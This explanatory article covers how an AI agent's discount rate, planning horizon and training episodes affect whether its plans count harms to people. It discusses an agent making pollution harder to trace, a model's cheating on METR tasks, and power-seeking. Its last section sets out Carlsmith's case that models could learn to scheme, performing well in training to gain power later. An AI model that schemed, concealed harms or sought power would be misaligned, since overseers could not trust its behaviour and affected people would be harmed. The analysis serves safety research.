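# How an AI agent's time horizon and discount rate affect its treatment of people and the environment

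## Objectives, horizons and the ways a harm can count in a plan

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to bring about some result. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that write and run code. An agent's time horizon is how far ahead it plans, and its discount rate is how much less weight it gives an outcome for coming later. Both matter to people and the environment because much of the harm a plan can do appears slowly. A spilled solvent may take years to reach a well, and the people who drink from the well may not learn why they are ill until even later. An agent that gives late outcomes little weight has little reason to avoid that spill. A far-sighted agent may have no reason to avoid it either, if its objective doesn't refer to those people and their illness doesn't interfere with achieving it.

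### The value of a plan

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. The model divides the world into states, lists the actions available in each state, and gives the probability of every possible next state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and a plan is the course of action that follows from the policy.

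The objective is what the agent's choices are optimised for. In the model, this is the reward added up over time. In real systems, the word covers both the reward signal in training and the goal that the system learns from it, which can differ. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When placed among plenty of keys, the agent collected them and ignored the chests.

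To compare two plans, the agent adds up the rewards each would bring, shrinking every reward according to its delay:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t (the expected reward, if chance plays a part), and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies an outcome's weight by γ. The discount rate is the percentage of its weight an outcome loses per step, which is 10% at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99, so a high rate means a low factor. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls γ itself the discount rate, as is common in machine learning. Weights other than γᵗ are also possible. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) lets the weight be any function of delay, and notes that a hyperbolic curve is the usual model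 for people.

An agent with discount factor γ has an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, the span within which outcomes carry most of their weight. This is also the value of a plan that yields a reward of 1 at every step for ever, which is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …. At γ = 0.9 the sum is 10, so the endless stream is worth exactly as much as ten undiscounted rewards. At γ = 0.99 it is 100. The first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight at γ = 0.9, and the first hundred carry about 63% at γ = 0.99.

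| Discount factor γ | Weight lost per step | Effective horizon | Weight at step 10 | Weight at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 step | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 |

An agent is patient if its γ is near 1, and myopic if it optimises only the next step or a very short span. Turner and colleagues note that at γ = 0, the best policy greedily takes the highest reward available in the next state.

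These horizons are measured in steps, which can be any length. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is under two minutes if a step is one second and a century if it is one year. If a step is one day, an outcome one year away keeps less than 3% of its weight. An outsider therefore needs to know the length of the step as well as γ to judge whether an agent is patient in human terms.

The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead that the agent considers at all, a limit separate from discounting. A chess program that searches twelve moves deep has a planning horizon of twelve, whether or not it discounts within those moves. At γ = 0.9, a loss of a million units a hundred steps away still counts as about 27 units today. But a loss beyond the planning horizon counts as zero, however large it is.

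Changing γ can reverse an agent's choice even when its objective and circumstances stay the same. Suppose an agent runs a factory, each step is a month, and the reward is 1 for every batch sold. It can keep selling one batch a month, or it can close for twenty months to rebuild and then sell three a month for good. At γ = 0.9, carrying on is worth 10 and rebuilding about 3.6. At γ = 0.99, carrying on is worth 100 and rebuilding about 245. Rebuilding becomes the better choice when γ rises above roughly 0.947.

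### Long tasks and long-run concern

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a different quantity with nearly the same name. Its "time horizons", which often appear in the news, measure ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a given reliability. To find it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks (mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity), runs the agent on the same set, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time. The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Calling this quantity a "task-length horizon" would make confusion less likely.

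METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR's June estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on whether METR counted the model's cheating as failure or success (*METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, eWeek, 2026). Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems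 and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

None of this shows how much weight an agent gives to next year. The hours measure how long the tasks take humans, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a week of human work in a day or two. More importantly, an agent can finish a long task by keeping track of many dependent steps without considering anything that happens afterward. Suppose an agent moves a company's records to a new database, and its objective is a score at delivery. It may order hundreds of operations correctly and still give no weight to whether the database fails the following spring. Even a steep discount need not stop an agent from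 finishing a long task. If the only reward available comes at the end, it is still the best one available after being multiplied by a tiny number. Discounting changes a choice when the agent could instead work toward a reward that arrives at a different date.

A model can also appear patient when its preferences are measured and still plan poorly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the language models they tested discounted the future several times less steeply than people do. Yet one of them, the small model Qwen3-4B, could not reliably identify which of two payments would arrive before a deadline. When offered a sum payable in six months or a larger one payable in ten years, with a deadline that only the smaller sum could meet, it picked the larger one about half the time.

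### Final goals, instrumental goals and side effects

Discounting applies to whatever the objective contains, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, as a person might play the piano for pleasure. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with a final goal, as a person might buy a train ticket to visit a friend.

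Instrumental convergence is the thesis that, for agents in general, many different final goals favour the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Money, for example, is useful to people whether they want to travel, raise children or endow a hospital. Turner and colleagues give an example from Atari games, where avoiding (virtual) death helps both an agent that aims to complete the game and one that aims to satisfy its curiosity.

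Thorstad points out that the usual statement of the thesis, due to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, combines the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. The second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Discounting can also keep an agent from pursuing something that would help it. Instrumental goals tend to require a sacrifice now for a later benefit, like the twenty months of rebuilding at the factory. An agent with γ = 0.9 would produce more batches in the long run by rebuilding, but it does not rebuild.

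A side effect is a change that a plan causes but that is not part of its objective. For example, a driver hurrying to a meeting goes through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian, when the driver's aim was only to arrive on time. Turner and colleagues retell a much larger example imagined by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet, including its people, into computing resources. The agent pursues the computers as an instrumental goal, and the deaths are a side effect.

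### Three ways a harm can enter the calculation

Suppose the agent in the factory example can save one batch's worth of money this month by emptying waste into a river, which will make people downstream ill thirty months later. Their illness can affect the agent's choice in any of three ways.

- **The objective counts it.** The designers have written the reward so that it falls by 5 if residents become ill.
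- **It reduces the agent's own later means.** The reward counts only batches, but the factory's workers live downstream, and their sickness costs it five batches.
- **People respond to it.** The residents trace the waste to the factory, and a court closes the plant for long enough to lose five batches.

The discount applies in the same way however a harm counts in the plan. With a monthly discount factor of γ = 0.9, a loss of 5 in thirty months counts as 0.21 today. With γ = 0.99, it counts as 3.7. If polluting saves 1 today, the impatient agent pollutes and the patient one pays for proper disposal. When the loss depends on how people respond, the probability of that response matters too. If the residents have only a one in five chance of tracing the waste, the expected loss at γ = 0.99 drops to 0.74. The patient agent then pollutes as well, and it would also have a reason to make the waste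 harder to trace.

Patience favours the residents in this example because the harm comes late and the gain comes early. It works against them when the timing is reversed. For example, a plan might cause an immediate injury, which the objective penalises by 5, and produce an extra tenth of a batch every month for ever. The extra output is worth 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99, so only the patient agent accepts the injury. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for an agent that values some goal strongly enough for feasible gains in it to outweigh the disvalue of human disempowerment. A long effective horizon can make a modest gain that large.

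Without any of the three links, the objective counts only batches, the residents do not work at the factory, and they never learn what made them ill. The illness then adds nothing to any rₜ, and γ³⁰ × 0 is 0 whether γ is 0.9 or 0.9999. An optimising agent would pollute for any gain, even a saving of a hundredth of a batch. It would do this even if it had nothing against the residents, because their health does not affect how it ranks plans.

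Turner and colleagues write the value of a policy in an equivalent form, as a sum over states of each state's reward multiplied by the total discounted visits the policy makes to it. A harm can therefore change this value in only two ways. It can change the rewards, which happens when the objective counts the harm, or it can change which states the agent goes on to visit, as sick workers and a court order both do.

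Researchers disagree about whether real systems have objectives this bare. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible, which gives every living person tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o that curing cancer quickly was its sole aim and asked whether it would do the same. The model refused and gave moral reasons. On Thorstad's reading, a system that has learned from a large amount of human writing also has competing aims, such as saving lives and preventing suffering, even when its instructions leave them out. If so, harm to people would count in the objective. But the exchange is weak evidence for this, because it is a single stated answer about a plan that anyone would recognise as monstrous. It does not establish how much weight the model's choices give to a slow leak into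 a river when the task is to sell batches and nobody has asked about the water.

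## Discount functions, and what a limited lifespan adds to them

An agent can discount later outcomes by multiplying their weight by γ for each step of delay, but economists and computer scientists have also studied several other discount functions. The choice of function affects how consistently an agent behaves over time, as well as how patient it is. Some functions lead an agent to abandon its plan even when nothing unexpected has happened. Others make it more patient as it gets older, so its early behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do later.

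### Six ways to weight the future

Comparing discount functions requires the date k when the agent chooses and the date t when a reward arrives. The delay is t − k. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) sets out most of the functions in use, and the table adds power discounting and average reward.

| Discount function | Weight, at date k, of a reward at date t | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
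| Exponential | γ^(t−k) | Has the same horizon at every age and keeps to its plans |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+κ(t−k)) | Discounts short delays steeply and long ones gently, and may drop its plans |
| Power | t^(−β), with β above 1 | Becomes more far-sighted with age and keeps to its plans |
| Fixed end date | 1 before date m, then 0 | Ignores everything from date m on and keeps to its plans |
| Moving window | 1 if t−k is less than H, otherwise 0 | Always looks H steps ahead and may drop its plans |
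| Average reward | the same for every date | Ignores any finite stretch of an endless life |

Exponential (or geometric) discounting reduces a reward's weight by the same percentage for each step of delay, as described earlier. Under hyperbolic discounting, that percentage falls as the delay grows. When the discount parameter κ is 1, waiting one step instead of none halves a reward's weight, but waiting 101 steps instead of 100 reduces it by only about 1%. A larger κ makes the agent less patient.

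A fixed end date suits an agent that knows when it will stop. If that date is the end of December, the agent gives full weight to a chemical spill on December 30 and none to a spill on January 2. With a moving window, the agent always looks the same distance ahead. If the factory agent from the previous section looks 24 months ahead, it gives no weight, when it decides to pollute, to the illness its waste will cause after 30 months. The illness enters the window six months later, when the waste is already in the water.

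Average reward does not use discounting. The agent maximises (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m as m, the number of steps, goes to infinity. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, criticises this objective because changing a finite number of terms does not affect an infinite average, so the agent can follow any policy for its first k steps without lowering its average reward. Even if its objective counted people's welfare, such an agent would be indifferent between always treating them well and harming them for a thousand years before treating them well for ever. Researchers who use average reward usually assume that the agent can always get back to a good state after a mistake. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, objects that mistakes in the real world can be permanent, as when a person loses an arm.

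### Plans that an agent later abandons

An agent is time-consistent if it sticks to its earlier plan when it learns nothing new. People often fail to do this. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they take $100 immediately over $110 the next day.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an agent's preference between two rewards as they get closer. At κ = 0.2 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/7 = 14.3 and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, so it takes the $100 instead. An agent that discounts exponentially never switches, because a one-day wait always multiplies the value by the same factor γ.

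Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discount function is time-consistent exactly when the relative weights of any two future dates stay the same as time passes. The economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 that if weights depend only on delay, only exponential discounting is time-consistent. Power discounting and a fixed end date are also time-consistent, because they attach weights to dates in the agent's life instead of to delays. Small departures from time-consistency, such as those caused by rounding errors in γ or by cutting off an exponential calculation at a large enough depth, do the agent little harm.

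Large departures from time consistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 now, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. An agent with a two-step window compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. It then compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it continues this way without ever collecting the reward. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4. Chess programs that search to a fixed depth also use a moving window, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that they avoid this problem because most strategic games do not have rewards arranged like this.

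Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated a similar trap. At each step, their agent could take a reward of 4 or start down a path that gave no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Over 200 steps, an agent earns 33,000 by always following the path and 792 by always taking the small reward. Exponential agents with γ of 0.6 or more followed the path, and those with γ of 0.4 or less took the small reward. One hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start down the path, so it never started and finished with 792.

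At κ = 10, the agent postpones endlessly because setting off now is worth 1000/51 = 19.6, while taking the 4 first and setting off one step later is worth 4 + 1000/61 = 20.4. At the next step it faces the same two values and makes the same choice. Lamont and colleagues report this behaviour at κ = 1.8, where setting off at once would be worth more under the formula they print. Their simulation is therefore better evidence for the pattern than for the value of κ that causes it.

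An agent that can foresee its own preference reversals has a reason to prevent them. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's later selves as opponents in a game, and give an example with made-up weights. The agent can take a reward of 4 now, which is worth 8 by its present weights. Or it can take 1 now and choose at the next step between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. By its present weights, this second option is worth 5 in total if it later takes the immediate 3, and 9 if it waits. But its weights will have changed by then, and it will take the immediate 3. The agent foresees this, so it takes the 4 now, because 8 is better than 5.

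If the agent could commit its later self to waiting, it would get 9 instead of 8, so it should be willing to give up anything worth less than 1 to make that commitment. People in this position lock their savings away or sign contracts. A program that can edit its own code or influence its successor's training could change the discount function itself.

By the agent's current preferences, its ideal successor keeps today's weights for each calendar date and never recalculates them, rather than discounting exponentially. This would make a hyperbolic agent more patient as time passed. At κ = 0.2 per day, a one-day delay starting today reduces a reward's weight by 17%. With the weights fixed, a one-day delay starting on day 100 reduces it by less than 1%. An observer who measured the agent's impatience before the change would therefore badly misjudge its behaviour a few months later.

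### Choosing a horizon for an ideal agent

Time consistency narrows the choice of discount function but doesn't determine how far ahead an agent should look. Hutter ran into this problem with AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that can learn about any environment a computer could simulate. Hutter meant AIXI to have no adjustable settings, but he found that the horizon remained as one significant arbitrary choice.

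An agent could plan up to the end of its lifetime, but its owners often decide how long to run it based on how well it performs, so nobody knows the lifetime in advance. Exponential discounting needs no end date, but someone must choose the discount factor γ, which fixes a time scale of 1/(1−γ) steps. For any such scale, some task needs a longer one. Hutter notes that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

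Letting the horizon go to infinity creates the problem he calls the laziness of immortal agents. In a simple example, an agent earns l days of holiday by first working √l days in a row, and only holidays bring reward. If it will live for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. If it will live for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer its life, the later the holiday begins, and with an endless life it works forever and never gets any reward. It could have alternated two days of work with four days off and been on holiday two-thirds of the time.

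Power discounting doesn't require choosing a single time scale. With β just above 1, an agent of age 10 gives a reward due at age 20 about half the weight of an immediate one. At age 1,000, the same ten-step delay reduces the weight by only about 1%. For a close relative of this function, 1/(t(t+1)), Hutter calculates that an agent of age k always places half of the total remaining weight on rewards in the next k steps, so its foresight grows in proportion to its age. He thinks people may be somewhat similar, since someone aged k rarely plans more than k years ahead.

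For AIXI, he preferred a discount function whose horizon eventually grows faster than any function a computer program could calculate. He was unsure, though, whether the choice of discount function would be a side issue or a central problem for any AI system that plans.

Early tests of such an agent are unreliable because its foresight grows. Lamont and colleagues ran a power-discounting agent with β = 1.01 in the same environment as their hyperbolic one. For about the first 100 steps, it took only the small reward. Then it began to alternate between collecting the large reward and returning to the small one for a few steps, and by the end it followed the long path every time. Its objective and discount function had not changed, but anyone who had tested it for only the first 100 steps would have classified it as myopic.

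### Time preference, growth and risk

All these functions describe how an agent discounts, but not why. An agent may care less about an outcome simply because it is later, which is pure time preference. It may expect to be richer later, so that a given gain or loss will matter less. Or it may doubt that it will still exist when the outcome occurs.

*Values in Time Discounting*, a 2017 paper, separates the time preference that economists attribute to individuals from the social discount rate they use for decisions that affect many people over generations. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) uses the standard rule for the social rate, named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

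r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. Economists divide a future benefit by 1 + r for each year of delay, so γ = 1/(1+r).

The best-known dispute over these numbers concerned climate change. In 2006, a review for the British government led by the economist Nicholas Stern called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, favoured smaller cuts at first. Much of their disagreement came from using different discount rates. The table uses the values economists commonly cite for each of them.

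| | δ | η | g | r | Present value of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

Preventing the loss is worth up to $249 billion today on Stern's figures, but less than $5 billion on Nordhaus's. Stern argued that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later. Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should fit the returns investors actually earn, since money spent on cutting emissions could have gone into other investments.

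Most of the gap between Nordhaus and Stern comes from the growth term, although people often describe their disagreement as one about pure time preference. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ of 0.1% and kept his own η and g, his rate would have been 4.1% and the future loss would still have been worth only about $18 billion. If environmental damage makes later generations poorer than present ones, g is negative, and a dollar lost later can count for more than a dollar lost now.

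An AI agent may have no growth term. The factory agent's thousandth batch adds as much to its reward as its first, which corresponds to η = 0, so the prospect of more batches later gives it no reason to discount them. An agent would have diminishing returns only if its designers deliberately wrote them into its objective or the system learned them.

Stern and Nordhaus both counted damage to people as a loss and disagreed only about how much weight to give it. An AI agent's objective may not count that damage as a loss.

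### How mortality enters the discount factor

Stern's δ was small but not zero because he allowed for a chance of about 0.1% a year that humanity would die out. That makes it a hazard rate, the chance per period that the agent, or its pursuit of its goal, comes to an end. Suppose an agent's pure time preference multiplies weights by β at each step, and it faces a constant hazard h. A reward t steps away has weight βᵗ from time preference, and the agent has a chance of (1−h)ᵗ of being there to receive it. Multiplying the two gives [β(1−h)]ᵗ, so the discount factor is

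γ = β(1−h)

An agent with no time preference (β = 1) and a 1% chance of ending each month (h = 0.01) therefore behaves as if it discounted at γ = 0.99 per month. Its effective horizon is 1/h, or 100 months, which is roughly how long it can expect to last. If β is also 0.99, the horizon falls to about 50 months.

The idea that mortality gives people a reason to discount the future is much older than the formula. Fisher (1930), in *The theory of interest*, quotes the nineteenth-century economist John Rae, who held that if people could live and enjoy life for ever, and were guided by reason alone, a pain a hundred years away would deserve as much attention as one a hundred minutes away. Fisher's own example of the opposite case was the unmarried sailor, who spent freely because he might drown on the next voyage. Being unmarried mattered because Fisher expected the risk of death to increase impatience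 most in people who had nobody they wished to leave an income to.

Menahem Yaari gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 1965, by weighting the benefit from each later year by the probability of being alive to enjoy it. In continuous time, this means adding the mortality rate μ to the rate of time preference ρ, as *Population aging and endogenous economic growth* does. Its model also includes a kind of insurance that Yaari proposed, in which savers who die leave their wealth to those who survive. The insurance raises the survivors' return on savings by μ, which cancels the effect of the higher discount rate on how much they save. So a mortal agent need not save less if it has such insurance.

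So far the agent has known its hazard rate. If it is instead uncertain, and its beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its average chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1+kt), which is the hyperbolic discount function. Peter Sozou showed this in 1998, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) restates his result for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards.

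This is because the distant future matters mainly when the hazard is low. If an agent knows that the hazard is 0.1 a year, a reward in 100 years has a weight of about 0.00005. If 0.1 is only the average of the hazards it thinks possible, the weight is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is about 2,000 times as much.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) warns that preferences may reverse when the expected hazard changes over time. This happens if the agent starts from the same guess about the hazard every day, as with the people choosing between $100 and $110. If it instead treats each year survived as evidence that the hazard is low, its weights pass Lattimore and Hutter's test and it keeps to its plans. It also becomes more patient as its average guess falls, for example from 0.1 a year at the start to 0.01 after 90 safe years.

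Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, study how human impatience evolved. In their basic model, natural selection favours people whose discount rate equals the mortality rate plus the population growth rate. Delaying a child is a disadvantage because the parent may die first and because other families multiply in the meantime. Longer life by itself does not make these people more patient, because a fall in mortality raises population growth by the same amount and leaves the sum unchanged.

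The basic model cannot account for how impatient people are. Robson and Samuelson cite studies that put people's discount rates as high as 12 to 20% a year, while mortality during human evolution was about 1 to 4% a year for most ages and long-run population growth was close to zero. They explain the gap by arguing that many deaths came from shared disasters such as droughts and epidemics. If each person independently has a 90% chance of surviving the year, a large population loses a tenth of its members. If there is instead a 10% chance each year that everyone dies, the population will eventually disappear. Shared risks slow long-run growth without changing the trade-offs that selection favours, so evolved discount rates can exceed mortality plus growth.

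They also criticise Sozou for assuming that evolution ultimately favours maximising total consumption without discounting. In their own model, people would discount future consumption even if it were certain.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) apply the distinction between individual and shared risks to human extinction. If m is an individual's chance of dying in a given year and M is the chance that humanity dies out that year, a selfish person's discount factor is (1−M)(1−m). Someone who cares equally about all their descendants can ignore m and use 1−M, as long as births replace deaths. With m at 2% and M at 0.1%, the effective horizon is about 48 years for the selfish person and 1,000 years for the person who cares about their descendants.

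Children cannot offset extinction, however, which leads to the paradox in the title. The more dangerous people believe the world to be, the less weight they give the future and the less they gain by protecting it. Halving an extinction risk of 1% a year raises humanity's expected future from about 100 years to 200, while halving a risk of 10% raises it only from 10 years to 20. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people might still support a measure if they were convinced it would lower the risk itself.

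### What can end a machine's goal

An AI system has no body that ages, but its developer may retire or retrain it within months. A hazard rate that stays constant with age describes some machines better than it describes people. Growiec and Prettner's model makes this assumption, which economists call "perpetual youth" and accept as a simplification in the human case.

Which hazard matters depends on what the objective counts. If it counts only rewards that this running system receives, the system is like Fisher's unmarried sailor, and nothing after the run ends counts toward its objective. If the objective is about the state of the world, the agent's own end matters less. Suppose its final goal is for a valley to have a full reservoir in fifty years. If the developer shuts the agent down after it has finished the dam, the dam still holds water. Shutdown lowers the value only of plans that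 need someone to continue them.

An AI agent's copies and successors could keep pursuing its goal after it stops running. A server failure may stop one system while a thousand others with the same goal carry on. Retraining can do the opposite, removing the goal while the hardware keeps running and the product keeps its name. The hazard to a system can therefore be very different from the hazard to its goal.

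Growiec and Prettner's formulas give a sense of how large the difference could be. They cover a case in which each descendant carries on only part of what matters to the parent, as a child carries half of a parent's genes. Suppose that each running copy has a 10% chance of being shut down each month, that new copies replace the lost ones, and that the developer has a 1% chance each month of abandoning the whole line. These figures are illustrative, and the model was built for people.

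| What the agent's objective counts | Discount factor per month | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Only what happens while this copy runs | 0.891 | 9 months |
| A line of successors that each inherit half of the goal, as in the genetic case | 0.939 | 16 months |
| A line of successors that each inherit the whole goal | 0.99 | 100 months |

Replacement lengthens an agent's horizon only to the extent that its successors keep the goal, and it doesn't help if something ends all the copies at once. This second limit may be tighter for AI systems than for families, because copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and usually the same developer. One decision to withdraw the model can stop them all, as one drought could kill a whole band of hunter-gatherers. The risk of replacement may also affect when an agent acts, since an agent that expects to lose its chance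 may hurry instead of giving up.

An AI system's γ need not match any of these hazards. Growiec and Prettner stress that how people discount depends on their beliefs about risk, not the true risks. A machine's discounting may not even depend on beliefs, since a programmer can set γ to 0.99 whether the system will run for a week or a century.

People argued online early on about whether a machine that does not age should discount at all. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked pure time preference on the blog Overcoming Bias, rejecting the idea that it is fundamentally 5% more important for a poor family to have clean water in 2008 than for a similar family to have it in 2009. His view is close to Rae's, and a machine that does not age lacks one of the usual excuses for departing from it.

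The case for keeping a discount is partly technical. Without one, many different plans can each earn infinite total reward over an endless life, which leaves no way to rank them. An unlimited horizon can also lead to endless delay, as it does for Hutter's immortal agent. Lattimore and Hutter describe a way around this, proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, in which the environment supplies the discounting through rewards that shrink over time and risks that the agent includes in its predictions. A machine built this way would give a family's clean water in a hundred years the same importance as clean water today, provided its objective counted the family. But it would put less effort into a plan that depended on the machine still running then to supply the water.

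## How training sets an AI system's horizon, and attempts to keep it short

Many AI agents learn through reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward than expected. Developers divide this training into episodes, such as a game of chess or an attempt to fix a bug. The discount factor γ and the length of the episode determine which consequences of an action can affect training. The trained system's goals may still extend past the end of an episode or stop well short of it.

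### Which consequences training can reward

Training credits each action with the discounted rewards that follow it in the same episode, but not with any that would have come after the episode ends. With no discounting (γ = 1) and episodes of 50 steps, the first action gets full credit for a reward on step 50 and none for one that would have come on step 51.

Suppose developers train the factory agent in a simulator where, as before, dumping waste adds 1 to the reward and subtracts 5 thirty months later, when residents become ill. If each episode covers 24 months, it ends before anyone becomes ill, so the agent never receives the penalty and learns to dump. More episodes of the same length would not change that, even though the designers included the illness in the reward.

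If episodes last 60 months, only waste dumped in the first 30 months causes illness before the episode ends. An agent that can see the date may learn to dispose of its waste properly for 30 months and dump it after that. If it cannot see the date and γ is close to 1, the average penalty for dumping is 2.5, which is more than dumping saves, so it learns never to dump. It then also avoids causing illnesses that would appear after the episode, although training never penalised it for those illnesses.

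A system can also end up with a shorter horizon than its episodes. When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, it is hard to determine which of several hundred actions led to it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on language-model agents that carry out long tasks, describes this as the field's central technical problem, because the reward signal gets sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. Training may therefore do little to discourage a careless early action, even if the damage occurs within the episode. To address this, researchers train other models to score each step. Some scores reflect how promising a step looks, so part of the agent's foresight comes from the scoring model's forecast.

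Developers rarely publish how long the training episodes of their commercial agents are. Episodes in published experiments can be very short. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used two-step episodes with language models and kept some details of the training procedure proprietary. METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete don't show how long its training episodes were, because a model that can finish a week of human work may have learned to do it from much shorter episodes. Very long episodes are impractical. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) points out that a developer training an agent to maximise a company's yearly profit could not wait a year for each of the many episodes needed.

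### Goals that extend past the episode

The episode that developers define may differ from the span of time that training responds to. Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" for the unit developers pick because it seems natural, such as a chess game or a conversation with a user. The "incentivised episode" is the span over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivised episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because consequences after July 1 can't affect the training.

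The difference matters when one episode can affect the next. For example, an agent might choose each day between taking a reward of 1 and giving 10 to the next day's agent, while developers treat each day as an episode. In similar tests by David Krueger and colleagues in 2020, which Carlsmith describes, agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method (which directly strengthens actions that earned more reward) learned to take the reward. But some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, cooperated almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored rewards from later episodes. Q-learning tracks the average reward that has followed each action. An agent that usually cooperates also usually starts the day with a gift from the day before, so the algorithm comes to associate cooperating with high reward.

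Selection among trained systems can have a similar effect. In Carlsmith's example, developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed early games to improve its final performance would have an advantage, even if training treated each game separately.

A system's goals can also reach further than the incentivised episode. An agent rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting as many as possible in that time, or as many as possible over all time. Both goals could earn the same reward in training. Carlsmith compares this with human evolution, which has never selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years later, though some people care about the world that far ahead.

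Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could acquire long-term goals. In the first, the model acquires such a goal without considering how training works, and the goal survives because it leads to good enough performance. In the second, the model first comes to understand the training process. A long-term goal would then give it a reason to earn high reward, because performing well in training might help it gain power later. Training might therefore give the model a long-term goal because doing so improves its score. Carlsmith uses the term "scheming" for performing well in training in order to gain power later.

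Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in the second route. Training changes a model in small steps, and it may not be able to turn an ordinary model into a schemer if each step has to raise the reward. Before a model understands its training, a long-term goal is also a handicap whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the episode. In 2023, Carlsmith's personal estimate of the chance of scheming was about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that understood its situation and had been trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

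Training on month-long episodes penalises a model for ignoring consequences within the month, but it puts no direct pressure on the model to care about the following year. Still, Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and predicts them better, so it already has much of what it would need to pursue a long-term goal. He also suspects that a model trained to care about a month or a year would more readily extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes, but calls this a hazy intuition that he can't justify.

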